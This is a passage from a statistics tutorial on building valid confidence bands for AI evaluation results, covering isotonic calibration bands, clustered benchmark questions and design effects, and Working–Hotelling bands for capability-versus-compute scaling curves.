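*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) offers both kinds of band in its CORP reliability diagram, which plots the pool-adjacent-violators estimate. The algorithm determines the bins, so the analyst can't change the picture by choosing different ones. With equal bins instead, diagrams of one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins. The CORP bands are pointwise, however, because their limits come from the spread of the estimate at each forecast value.

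### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

When confidences vary continuously, resampling the answers and refitting the curve doesn't work as a way to get a narrower isotonic band, even in very large samples.

The isotonic estimate is computed by sorting the answers by confidence, plotting the running total of right answers, and taking the slope of the highest convex curve that fits underneath the plot. Near any point where the success rate is rising, the true running total bends upward like a parabola. The estimate depends on both this bend and the noise, over a window whose width shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. As a share of all $n$ answers, both are of order $n^{-2/3}$ across that window, so neither becomes negligible relative to the other as $n$ grows.

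The bootstrap treats the original sample as the truth, but the sample's running total is a parabola plus the original noise, which is as large as the new noise from resampling. The bootstrap therefore simulates noise around the wrong curve, and collecting more data doesn't help because the relative sizes of the parabola and the two sources of noise stay the same. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) similarly attributes the bootstrap's failure in a related problem, estimating a density that never rises, to a mean function that the bootstrap does not reproduce.

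Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010), in *Inconsistency of bootstrap*, studied that density problem and found that the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge, although one step of their argument relies on simulation. Resampling from the fitted monotone curve also fails. Smoothing the fitted curve before resampling restores the parabola and works, as does drawing much smaller resamples. Tran, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling for the bootstrap*, prove that resampling from a sufficiently smooth generative model of the data also works for isotonic regression. Their result covers only one point on the curve, and it needs the smoothness assumptions that the isotonic band avoids.

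This is a reason for caution about CORP's confidence bands, which resample outcomes from the fitted isotonic curve. In simulations, the coverage of nominal 90% bands was generally accurate or slightly too high, but all the simulated forecasts were calibrated. The consistency bands are better justified because they resample from the diagonal, which is the curve under test and has no noise.

### Adding up the errors

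Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, avoids both bins and smoothing by plotting a running total of the errors. Sort the answers by confidence, let $S_i$ be the confidence and $R_i$ the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and plot

$$C_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^k(R_i-S_i)$$

against $k/n$. The slope between two points on the plot is the average gap between success rate and confidence over that stretch. A flat line indicates good calibration and a falling line indicates overconfidence. Height alone means little, since it carries over from earlier answers.

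In the ten-value example, the line ends at −0.069. The last three confidence values cover 30% of the answers, and the line drops by 0.044 over them, so the average gap there is about 15 percentage points.

Even a calibrated model's line wanders, and Tygert warns that a random walk can look as if it is drifting. A triangle at the origin of the plot shows the scale of the noise. Its height is

$$\sigma=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^nS_i(1-S_i)},$$

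which is about 0.013 in the example. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, turn the plot into a test. For a calibrated model in a large sample, the line's greatest distance from zero, divided by $\sigma$, behaves like the greatest distance that a standard Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) travels from its start. That exceeds 2.24 only 5% of the time. In the example it is 5.2.

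With enough data, the test provably detects any fixed pattern of miscalibration. Binned calibration errors lack this guarantee if the bins keep narrowing while each holds only a few answers, because the noise within each bin then never averages out. On 1,281,167 ImageNet pictures, the cumulative plot made it easy to see that an image classifier was well calibrated on the predictions it made with at least 97% confidence, which were a third of the total.

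A reader can use the plot to make claims about stretches chosen after seeing it. With 1,000 independent answers, there is a 95% probability that noise changes the average gap by at most about 13 points in every stretch holding 30% of the answers. This limit comes from the distribution of the range of a Brownian motion. The 15-point gap at the top of the example is slightly larger than the limit. But the plot bounds only averages over stretches, so a researcher still needs a band to bound the success rate at a given confidence.

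### Showing that a model is calibrated well enough

A model may pass a calibration test because it is well calibrated or because the sample is too small to reveal miscalibration. A confidence band can provide evidence that the model is well calibrated. If the whole 95% band lies within 5 points of the diagonal, then so does the true curve, with 95% confidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this an inverted goodness-of-fit test, because it tries to reject the hypothesis that the model is miscalibrated by more than a set amount. The R package *calibrationband* (Dimitriadis, Henzi and Puke, 2022) computes both the band and the test.

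The researcher doesn't have to fix the 5 points in advance. The largest distance between the diagonal and either edge of the band is a 95% upper confidence limit on the miscalibration. In the ten-value example, this distance is about 28 points and occurs where the model's stated confidence is 95%. The band runs from 0.667 to 0.890 there, so the model is overconfident by between 6 and 28 points.

Useful guarantees take a lot of data. For a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, the band comes within 10 percentage points of the diagonal at about 24,000 answers and within 5 at about 190,000, by the same kind of rough calculation as before. A model that uses only ten confidence values needs far fewer, about 1,100 answers at each value for the band to come within 5 points.

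Separate exact intervals would need only about 790 answers at each value. If such a model is calibrated, its success rate rises by 5 points from one value to the next, and pooling stops being worthwhile at roughly 85 answers per value. Isotonic bands are more useful when there are many distinct confidences or when the curve is flatter than the diagonal. The researcher should choose between the methods before looking at which answers are right.

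### When accuracy falls as confidence rises

The positive claim depends heavily on the isotonic assumption, because a dip in the true curve could lie outside the band. A benchmark's scoring can create such a dip. If the refusals that ConfidenceBench records at 25% confidence count as wrong, the success rate at 25% may be lower than at 20%.

A large enough violation of the isotonic assumption makes the band's lower limit exceed its upper limit. Suppose that, in a diagram with ten confidence values, 90 of 100 answers are right at 80% confidence but only 60 of 100 at 90% confidence. The lower limit at 80% is 0.765, and under the isotonic assumption it also applies at 90%, where the upper limit is 0.755. No success rate satisfies both limits, so the researcher can reject the assumption at the 5% level.

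This happened with one of the birth-weight models, which treated the length of pregnancy as a single continuous variable. Its limits crossed for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%. Since a calibrated model can't have a falling curve, the crossing also ruled out calibration in that range.

The check often misses non-isotonic curves in small samples. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, a curve with a 27-point fall in the middle produced a crossing in 14% of data sets with 1,024 observations and 81% with 2,048. For an 8-point fall, the rate was 16% with 16,384 observations and 89% with 32,768. On a benchmark with a thousand questions, finding no crossing is poor evidence that the curve is isotonic.

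A researcher who doubts the assumption can relax it. If the success rate never falls by more than $\gamma$ from any lower confidence to any higher one, widening the band by $\gamma$ on each side restores the guarantee. In the ten-value example, allowing for falls of up to 5 points raises the upper limit at 85% confidence from 0.830 to 0.880, so the band no longer shows overconfidence there. At 95% confidence the upper limit becomes 0.940, so the model is still overconfident.

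## What if benchmark questions are not independent?

The bands described so far assume that the answers are independent. But benchmark questions often come in groups, called clusters, and a model that fails one question in a cluster is likely to fail the others. Clustered answers contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so a band that ignores the clusters is too narrow.

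### Where clusters come from

Some clusters come from templates, as in GSM-Symbolic, a grade-school mathematics benchmark with many versions of each problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on it and found that the template explained about three quarters of the variation in success between versions. Other questions share a source. The reading benchmark DROP has several questions about each passage, MGSM has 250 problems that are each translated into ten languages, and the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories.

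Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. In ConfidenceBench, for example, each model answers every question three times. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, samples 50 answers to each of eight questions and treats the question, not the answer, as the unit of analysis.

Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also choose their unit of analysis explicitly in *Please Reach Out*, a study of how often language models give referrals for professional help to people who disclose symptoms of depression or anxiety. The 840 prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, with five paraphrases each. To test whether earlier conversation changes the referral rate, they average the results within each symptom and run t-tests on the 42 averages.

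The test on the 42 symptom averages works however correlated the prompts about a symptom are, as long as the symptoms are independent of one another, because the spread of the averages reflects that correlation. It doesn't assume that these prompts are perfectly correlated, which is the paper's reason for calling it conservative. The only drawback is a critical value of 2.02 instead of 1.96. The paper's logistic regressions, however, treat the 840 prompts as separate observations. They adjust for each symptom's overall referral rate, but the errors on five paraphrases of one statement can still be correlated.

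Independence matters for safety claims as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a benchmark needs, and states that the trials must be approximately independent. If 1% of prompts elicit a harmful response, a model has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without giving one. If the prompts are instead ten versions each of 30 templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the model has a 74% chance of giving no harmful responses.

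### The design effect

Suppose a bin holds $k$ clusters of $m$ answers each, so that $n=km$. Each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and different clusters are independent. The total for one cluster has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

because it contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances. Adding up the $k$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the bin's average:

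$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. At a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.9 with ten answers per cluster and 3.4 with 25. In the second case, 1,000 answers give about as much information as 294 independent ones. A cluster never gives more information than $1/\rho$ independent answers, however many answers it holds. At a correlation of 0.74, which Qiu estimated for GSM-Symbolic, that limit is 1.35, so extra versions of a template add almost no information.

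Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. On results from Anthropic models, accounting for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. The corresponding design effects are 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. MGSM has ten translations of each problem, so its design effect implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem.

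Miller also works through an example of repeated answers in which questions' success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance of an answer around its question's success rate is 1/6, so two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3. At that correlation, three answers to each of 1,000 questions give the same precision as 1,800 independent answers, and Nadaf's 400 answers to eight questions give the same precision as about 23.

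These figures describe an average over a whole benchmark. In a reliability diagram, $m$ counts only the cluster members that fall in the same bin. A model will probably give similar confidences to paraphrases of one question, which puts them in the same bin. If ten paraphrases instead get widely different confidences, each bin may contain only one of them, and the bin's design effect is then close to 1.

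The relevant correlation is also different, because it is between departures from the calibration curve. Questions in a cluster may be correlated just because they are all hard, and if a model is less confident on hard questions, its confidence already accounts for that difficulty. On SWE-bench, the typical correlation within a repository was about 0.034, but fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty. A researcher should therefore estimate the correlation from the diagram's residuals rather than reuse the one for overall accuracy.

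### What happens to a band that ignores clusters

Take a 95% band over ten independent bins, with its critical value of 2.80. If the true design effect is 1.9 in every bin, the real standard errors are $\sqrt{1.9}\approx1.38$ times as large as the calculated ones. Each bar then extends only $2.80/1.38\approx2.03$ real standard errors. It covers its true value 95.8% of the time, and all ten cover together with probability

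$$0.958^{10}\approx0.65.$$

The table repeats this calculation for other clusters, assuming that all members of a cluster fall in the same bin.

| Answers per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Coverage of one 95% interval | Joint coverage of a ten-bin 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 84% | 65% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 71% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 | 52% | 2% |

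The last row resembles a real case. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals for overall accuracy covered the true value 51% of the time.

### One multiplier per cluster

The repair changes two steps of the multiplier bootstrap. First, the standard error has to add up the residuals within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\hat s(x)=\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}w_i(x)\,e_i\Big)^2}.$$

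Squaring the inner sum produces a product for each pair of answers in the cluster. If the answers' residuals tend to have the same sign, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With equal weights, this standard error formula is Miller's.

Second, the simulation draws one normal number $\xi_c$ for each cluster instead of one for each answer:

$$Z^*(x)=\frac1{\hat s(x)}\sum_c\xi_c\sum_{i\in c}w_i(x)\,e_i.$$

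When every cluster lies inside a single bin, the critical value stays near 2.80, and the band widens because the standard errors are larger. When clusters spread across several bins, the shared multipliers also reproduce the correlation between those bins.

*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014) proves that a closely related bootstrap is valid for a whole estimated curve when there are many small clusters. For kernel smoothers, *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* (2024) explains that dependence within clusters can't be ignored when cluster sizes grow with the sample size. If clusters stay small and the answers in each one have widely different confidences, a narrow window rarely contains two answers from the same cluster.

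The researcher still has to decide what counts as a cluster. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, because many questions have easier and harder variants. Clustering by template would treat two variants of the same question as independent. Clustering by the broadest group whose members share something, here the original question, is usually the safe choice, but it leaves fewer clusters.

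### Few or unequal clusters

Clustered standard errors require many independent clusters. If all the answers in a bin come from one cluster, their residuals around the bin average sum to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero even though the data contain no information about how much clusters differ.

Ten clusters are better but still too few for the normal approximation. A $t$ distribution with nine degrees of freedom is more accurate if the clusters are the same size. It raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.26 for one interval, and from 2.80 to about 3.7 for a band over ten such bins. Having few clusters therefore widens a band more than a single interval, by 31% compared with 15%. Accuracy depends on the number of clusters in each bin or window, and a benchmark with 250 clusters may have only 25 in each of ten bins.

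Qiu tested the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, by drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from different numbers of templates.

| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score, points | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

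On SWE-bench, with 40 tasks, coverage of the cluster bootstrap was 91% for eight repositories, 53% for two and zero for one.

To correct for this, Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for accuracy on a single attempt, but coverage fell as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The correlation also differs between systems, mostly ranging from 0.007 to 0.073 across 129 SWE-bench submissions, so a value estimated from other systems is more accurate for a typical system than for any particular one.

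Unequal cluster sizes increase the design effect. Its formula then uses $\sum_c m_c^2/\sum_c m_c$ in place of the cluster size $m$, which gives large clusters extra weight. For 100 answers in ten equal clusters, this quantity is 10. For one cluster of 55 answers and nine of 5, it is 32.5, which raises the design effect from 1.9 to 4.15 at a correlation of 0.1. The multiplier bootstrap also becomes less reliable, because the random number assigned to the largest cluster determines much of the simulated error.

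MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, developed methods for data with few or unequal clusters. Their standard errors use a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time. In simulations, these methods were often much more reliable than existing ones, but they apply to linear regression and are unlikely to give reliable results for a bin with only two clusters.

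Modeling how clusters vary can help when data are scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. With small clustered samples, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage, but a Bayesian model did. It gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate.

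That comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat. Bowyer and colleagues average coverage over success rates drawn from the same prior that the method assumes, and an exact Bayesian interval always has correct coverage when averaged this way. They also tried other priors and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. A researcher could build a ten-bin band from such intervals by computing each one at the 99.5% level, the highest level they tested.

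Two recent Python packages automate parts of this work, but neither comes with a test of clustered bands. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents *evalstats*, which chooses an interval based on data type and sample size. The paper's simulations cover 15 to 100 items with one run each. Bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage in almost all settings, and for differences between two models' right-or-wrong scores, none reached it even with 100 items. The package also offers intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to future work.

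*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes a function that resamples whole clusters. The reported coverage check for its bootstrap intervals does not mention clustered data. It uses 200 simulated data sets, which can estimate a coverage rate near 95% only to within about 3 percentage points. Arawjo's results are a reason for caution here too, because the number of clusters limits a cluster bootstrap much as the number of items limits an ordinary one.

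### Errors that move the whole curve

A cluster can also include points at different positions on the horizontal axis. When researchers test every model on the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every point on the scaling curve. The scatter around the curve doesn't reveal this shift, because all the points move together.

For example, suppose 20 models with similar compute each answer the same 200 questions once. As in Miller's example, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the noise in each answer has variance 1/6. If the differences between questions are the same for every model, averaging over models reduces the answer noise to 0.6 points but leaves 2.0 points of error from the choice of questions. A band based on the scatter among models would be about 3.3 times too narrow. Testing more models would make this worse, because the band would keep narrowing while the error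 from the choice of questions stayed the same.

A shift that is the same at every point doesn't change the curve's shape. If the errors at two budgets have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has half the variance it would have with separate questions. Shared questions also lower the critical value slightly, from 2.80 to 2.72 for ten points with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. These benefits require the bootstrap to use the same multiplier for a question at every point on the curve.

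The models may themselves be a sample, and then the data have two kinds of cluster that cross each other. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki (2020), in *Inference for high-dimensional exchangeable arrays*, developed a multiplier bootstrap for such tables. With $Q$ questions and $M$ models, it simulates the error of an average as

$$\frac1Q\sum_q\xi_q\,(\bar Y_{q\cdot}-\bar Y)+\frac1M\sum_j\eta_j\,(\bar Y_{\cdot j}-\bar Y),$$

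where $\bar Y_{q\cdot}$ is the average for question $q$ over all models and $\bar Y_{\cdot j}$ is the average for model $j$ over all questions. Each question and each model has its own random normal multiplier, $\xi_q$ or $\eta_j$. The method extends to many averages at once, as a band requires, by keeping the same multipliers for all of them.

The error bound depends on the number of questions or the number of models, whichever is smaller. A table of 1,000 questions and eight models is therefore a small sample for claims about models in general, and adding questions doesn't change that.

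The theory also requires real variation between questions and between models. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) similarly warns that its own bootstrap's guarantee can fail when the observations are independent. In that case, both sums in Chiang and colleagues' formula include the same noise, so the simulated variance is twice the true variance and the bars are about 41% too wide.

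Measurements over time can be dependent without forming clear clusters. *Simultaneous Nonparametric Inference of Time Series* (Liu and Wu, 2010) studies curves smoothed from such data. If dependence fades quickly, the largest error in the curve has the same limiting distribution as with independent data. Observations with similar values of the horizontal variable usually come from times far apart, so the observations in a narrow smoothing window are almost independent.

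Liu and Wu show that when dependence fades slowly and the bandwidth is wide, the largest error in a density estimate, suitably scaled, instead behaves like the absolute value of a single normal variable. One random number therefore determines the size of the error along the whole curve, much as a hard set of questions does for a scaling curve.

Their reassuring result does not apply to a plot of capability against time, because each window contains observations that are close together in time. Dette and Wu (2021), in *Confidence surfaces for the mean of locally stationary functional time series*, handle this case by dividing the residuals into short blocks of consecutive observations. They multiply each block by one random number and reuse that number in every window that contains the block. To limit the effect of smoothing bias, they subtract the second half of each block from the first,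 which cancels a slowly changing error in the fit. Blocks must be long enough to capture the dependence but much shorter than the smoothing window. With 20 or 30 models on a plot, there may be no block length that satisfies both.

### These questions or all questions like them?

How wide a band should be depends on its estimand, the quantity it is meant to cover. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population, because the aim is usually to measure a skill. But a researcher may only want to know a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The only uncertainty then comes from randomness in the model's answers, because the questions are fixed.

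With $n$ independent questions and $K$ answers to each, the two variances of the average score are

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\Big(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\Big)}_{\text{population of questions}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}}_{\text{fixed list}},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between questions' success rates and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of an answer around its question's success rate. More answers per question can make the second variance as small as the researcher likes, but the first never falls below $V_{\text{between}}/n$.

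Nadaf's study has eight questions and 50 answers to each. With that design and the variances from Miller's example, the standard error is 2.0 points for the fixed list of questions and 10.4 points for the population of questions. Either could be the right one to report, but a reader who mistakes the first for the second would greatly overestimate how much the study shows about other questions.

The estimand also determines how to draw the multipliers:

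| Claim | Random multipliers |
|---|---|
| These models on these questions | One per answer, applied to its distance from that question's own average |
| These models on all questions of this kind | One per question, or per cluster of related questions |
| All models of this kind on all questions of this kind | One per question or cluster, and one per model |

The first row requires at least two answers to each question. The analyst must multiply the distances by $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}$ because each answer pulls its question's average towards itself. With only one answer per question, the ordinary formula for independent answers is still safe for a fixed list. It includes the variation between questions, so the bars are wider than necessary, by about 22% in Miller's example.

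For the second row, the researcher has to specify which population the claim is about. If a benchmark has ten translations of each of 250 problems, a claim about new problems rests on 250 clusters, not 2,500 independent questions. SWE-bench contains 12 repositories, so a claim about software in general rests on 12 clusters. If the claim is only about tasks in those repositories, the researcher can treat the repositories as fixed categories.

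Qiu uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems in 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, to show how much this choice matters. When each sample contained all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, ordinary intervals covered the overall score only 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they covered it 99% of the time. Problems were correlated within combinations in both cases, but this did not reduce coverage when the mix was fixed.

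Many evaluations fall between the two estimands, because researchers test a model on part of a benchmark to estimate its score on the whole. If the sample includes $t$ of $T$ equally sized clusters, sampling without replacement multiplies the between-cluster part of the variance by $1-t/T$. With tasks from eight of ten repositories, only a fifth of that part remains. Without these corrections, Qiu's predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation were off by 13 to 35%.

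## Can capability against training compute carry a valid band?

A plot of capability against training compute can carry a valid band, but only if the researcher assumes a formula for the curve. Smoothed and isotonic bands let the data determine the curve's shape, which takes hundreds or thousands of answers. On a training-compute plot, each point is a whole model, and there may be only ten. Readers also tend to care most about the part of the curve that has no data, because they want to know what a larger model will be able to do.

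The vertical axis can show loss, benchmark accuracy or a less standard measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, plots models' persuasive effect relative to a control group against their effective pre-training compute.

### A few models, none of them drawn at random

Suppose a researcher has ten models whose training compute is evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25.5}$ operations, so each used about three times as much as the one before. A smoothing window that spans a factor of ten in compute holds two or three models. At $10^{27.5}$ operations, a hundred times the compute of the largest model, the window is empty.

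The theory of smoothed bands also treats the compute values as random draws, but developers choose them. This doesn't matter once the curve has a formula, because the band can then be calculated with the compute values taken as given.

A more serious problem is that models from one developer share data and training recipes, so they tend to lie above or below the curve together. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards where many models have the same pre-training compute because they share a base model. If larger models are also newer, the slope mixes the effect of compute with that of better recipes. Zhang and colleagues found that the best mathematics scores at a given compute kept rising over time.

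Developers also choose which models to release. If a developer trains two models at each scale and releases the better one, the released models will score above the curve on average. When scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average excess is 1.7 points. The released models' scores also scatter 17% less, so a band fitted to them is too high and too narrow for an ordinary training run.

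Researchers select benchmarks as well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screened eleven benchmarks and kept eight. It dropped WinoGrande, where accuracy stayed at chance at every budget, and BoolQ, where accuracy fell as compute grew. It also dropped COPA, where accuracy improved, because COPA has only 100 questions and would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance of the average. This screening makes sense for comparing training methods, but an average over benchmarks chosen because they rise with compute is poor evidence that capability in general rises with compute.

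### A band for a straight line

The simplest formula is a straight line in $z$, the base-10 logarithm of compute. Let $\bar z$ be the average of $z$ over the $n$ models, and let $S=\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2$. If the scores scatter around the line independently and normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the fitted line at $z$ is

$$s(z)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S}}.$$

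The first term comes from the error in the line's height at $\bar z$ and the second from the error in its slope. These two errors are independent, so we can write them as $\sigma U/\sqrt n$ and $\sigma V/\sqrt S$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The standardised error at $z$ is then

$$Z(z)=\frac{pU+qV}{\sqrt{p^2+q^2}},\qquad p=\frac1{\sqrt n},\quad q=\frac{z-\bar z}{\sqrt S}.$$

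By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value never exceeds $\sqrt{U^2+V^2}$, and at one value of $z$ it reaches that limit. The largest standardised error along the whole line is therefore exactly $\sqrt{U^2+V^2}$. When $\sigma$ has to be estimated from the residuals, which leaves $\nu=n-2$ degrees of freedom, the chance that this maximum $W$ exceeds $c$ is

$$P(W>c)=\left(1+\frac{c^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\nu/2}.$$

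With ten models, setting the chance that the band misses any part of the line to 5% gives $c=2.99$, compared with 2.31 for an interval at one point. If the researcher used 2.31 everywhere, the band would contain the whole line 87% of the time. The economist Holbrook Working and the statistician Harold Hotelling published this band in 1929. It needs no simulation or large-sample approximation.

The band covers the line over its infinite length, so extrapolating doesn't raise the critical value. The standard error does grow, and in the example it is about 1.7 times as large at $10^{27.5}$ operations as at the largest model. The table gives half-widths in percentage points for an estimated scatter of 3 points.

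| Training compute | 95% interval at that point alone | 95% band for the line | 95% interval for one new model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{23.25}$ (middle of the data) | ±2.2 | ±2.8 | ±7.3 |
| $10^{25.5}$ (largest model) | ±4.1 | ±5.3 | ±8.0 |
| $10^{26.5}$ | ±5.4 | ±7.0 | ±8.8 |
| $10^{27.5}$ | ±6.8 | ±8.8 | ±9.7 |

The last column is wider because it includes the scatter of individual models around the line. With unlimited data the band would shrink to nothing, but the interval for a new model would never be narrower than ±5.9. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that the width of its 95% prediction intervals for leaderboard scores comes mainly from variation between models' scores, not from error in the fitted curve. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores in a test that excluded the test model's same-size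 relatives from the fit.

Related models widen the band by increasing both the standard errors and the critical value. If the ten models are five pairs, and the two models in each pair have the same compute and the same error, there are only five independent observations. The standard errors are then 1.4 times as large and the critical value rises to 4.37, so a valid band is about twice as wide as one that treats all ten models as independent.

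The choice of compute budgets also affects the band's width. If five of the ten models used $10^{21}$ operations and the other five $10^{25.5}$, the band at $10^{27.5}$ would narrow from ±8.8 to ±6.1, but we could not then check whether the curve bends between those two budgets.

### The band assumes its formula is right

Suppose accuracy is 20% at $10^{21}$ operations and rises by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until the slope jumps to 15 points at $10^{24.5}$. Only two of the ten models lie above this kink. The fitted line predicts about 60% on average at $10^{27.5}$, but the true curve reaches 82.5%. The kink inflates the residuals, which widens the band, but only to about ±12 points. Even a test given the kink's location in advance would detect it only a little more than half the time.

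A gentle bend can also bias the fitted line substantially. Suppose the slope may change by up to 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, for example from 5 points to 6. The worst-case bias is then 1.5 points at the largest model but 8 points at $10^{27.5}$, where adding it to the band nearly doubles the width, to about ±17 points. With ten models, we would detect a steady bend of this size only about 13% of the time, so as with smoothing bias, the limit on curvature has to come from outside the data.

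A formula that fits the existing models better doesn't necessarily predict larger ones better. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared six formulas for loss on nine sets of training runs. In one test, they fitted each formula to the cheaper runs and predicted roughly the most expensive tenth. On small language models trained on children's stories, their own formula had the smaller error of the following two when fitted to all the runs, but it predicted the expensive ones much worse:

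| Formula | Typical error when fitted to all runs | Typical error on the most expensive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu's | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| An earlier formula for repeated data | 0.085 | 0.079 |

These errors are in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.076 is an error of about 8%. Their formula did better in most of the other tests. On the best-known set of language-model runs, its error on the expensive runs was 0.008, compared with 0.023 for the standard formula. But the two had similar errors when fitted to all the runs (0.014 and 0.018).

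*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer reversal with image models trained on ImageNet. Of the paper's four formulas, the one with the smallest error on the low-budget runs (0.8 accuracy points) had the largest error at higher budgets (9.5 points). The simplest formula, which uses only compute, had errors of 2.3 points on the low-budget runs and 5.1 points at higher budgets.

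No formula seems to be best everywhere. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests extrapolation to 20 times the largest compute in the fit, using fast statistical models trained on thousands of checkpoints in place of real training runs. When an adaptive search chose which runs to fit, one formula gave better predictions for vision-language models and another for language models. The search concentrated on configurations that performed well, and its data gave poor predictions of the best model size. A band computed from any one formula doesn't account for the choice of formula or for how the runs were selected.

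### Apparent jumps, real thresholds and ceilings

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the chance $p$ of getting each one right rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, from 50% at $10^{21}$ operations to 95% at $10^{25.5}$. If the steps are independent and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, its expected score is $p^{10}$. The first five of the ten models score below 3%, while the last three score 20%, 35% and 60%.

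If the researcher has scores for the separate steps, a band can avoid this problem. Raising both limits of a band for $p$ to the tenth power gives a band for the score, because an increasing transformation keeps the curve between its limits. For example, limits of 77% and 83% on $p$ become limits of 7% and 16% on the score. If the researcher has only the final scores, the small models are nearly useless for estimating the slope, because the expected numbers of correct answers for the first three are only about 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 out of 200.

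In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" capabilities that appear suddenly at scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create this appearance, and Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also say that nonlinear scoring can produce apparent emergence. But Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their review of the dispute in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that performance on individual tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics.

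Some thresholds are real. In the sparse parity task, a small network must learn whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are on, without being told which bits count. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that neither the loss nor the error rate observably improves for the first few hundred training steps, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

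Their formula allows for breaks. With one input $x$, such as compute, a version with a single break is

$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\Big(\frac{x^{c_1}}{d}\Big)^{1/f}\right)^{-f},$$

where $y$ is the loss or error rate and $f$ is positive. Apart from the floor $a$, this is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope $-c_0$ before the break and $-(c_0+c_1)$ after it. The break occurs where $x^{c_1}=d$, and $f$ controls how gradual it is.

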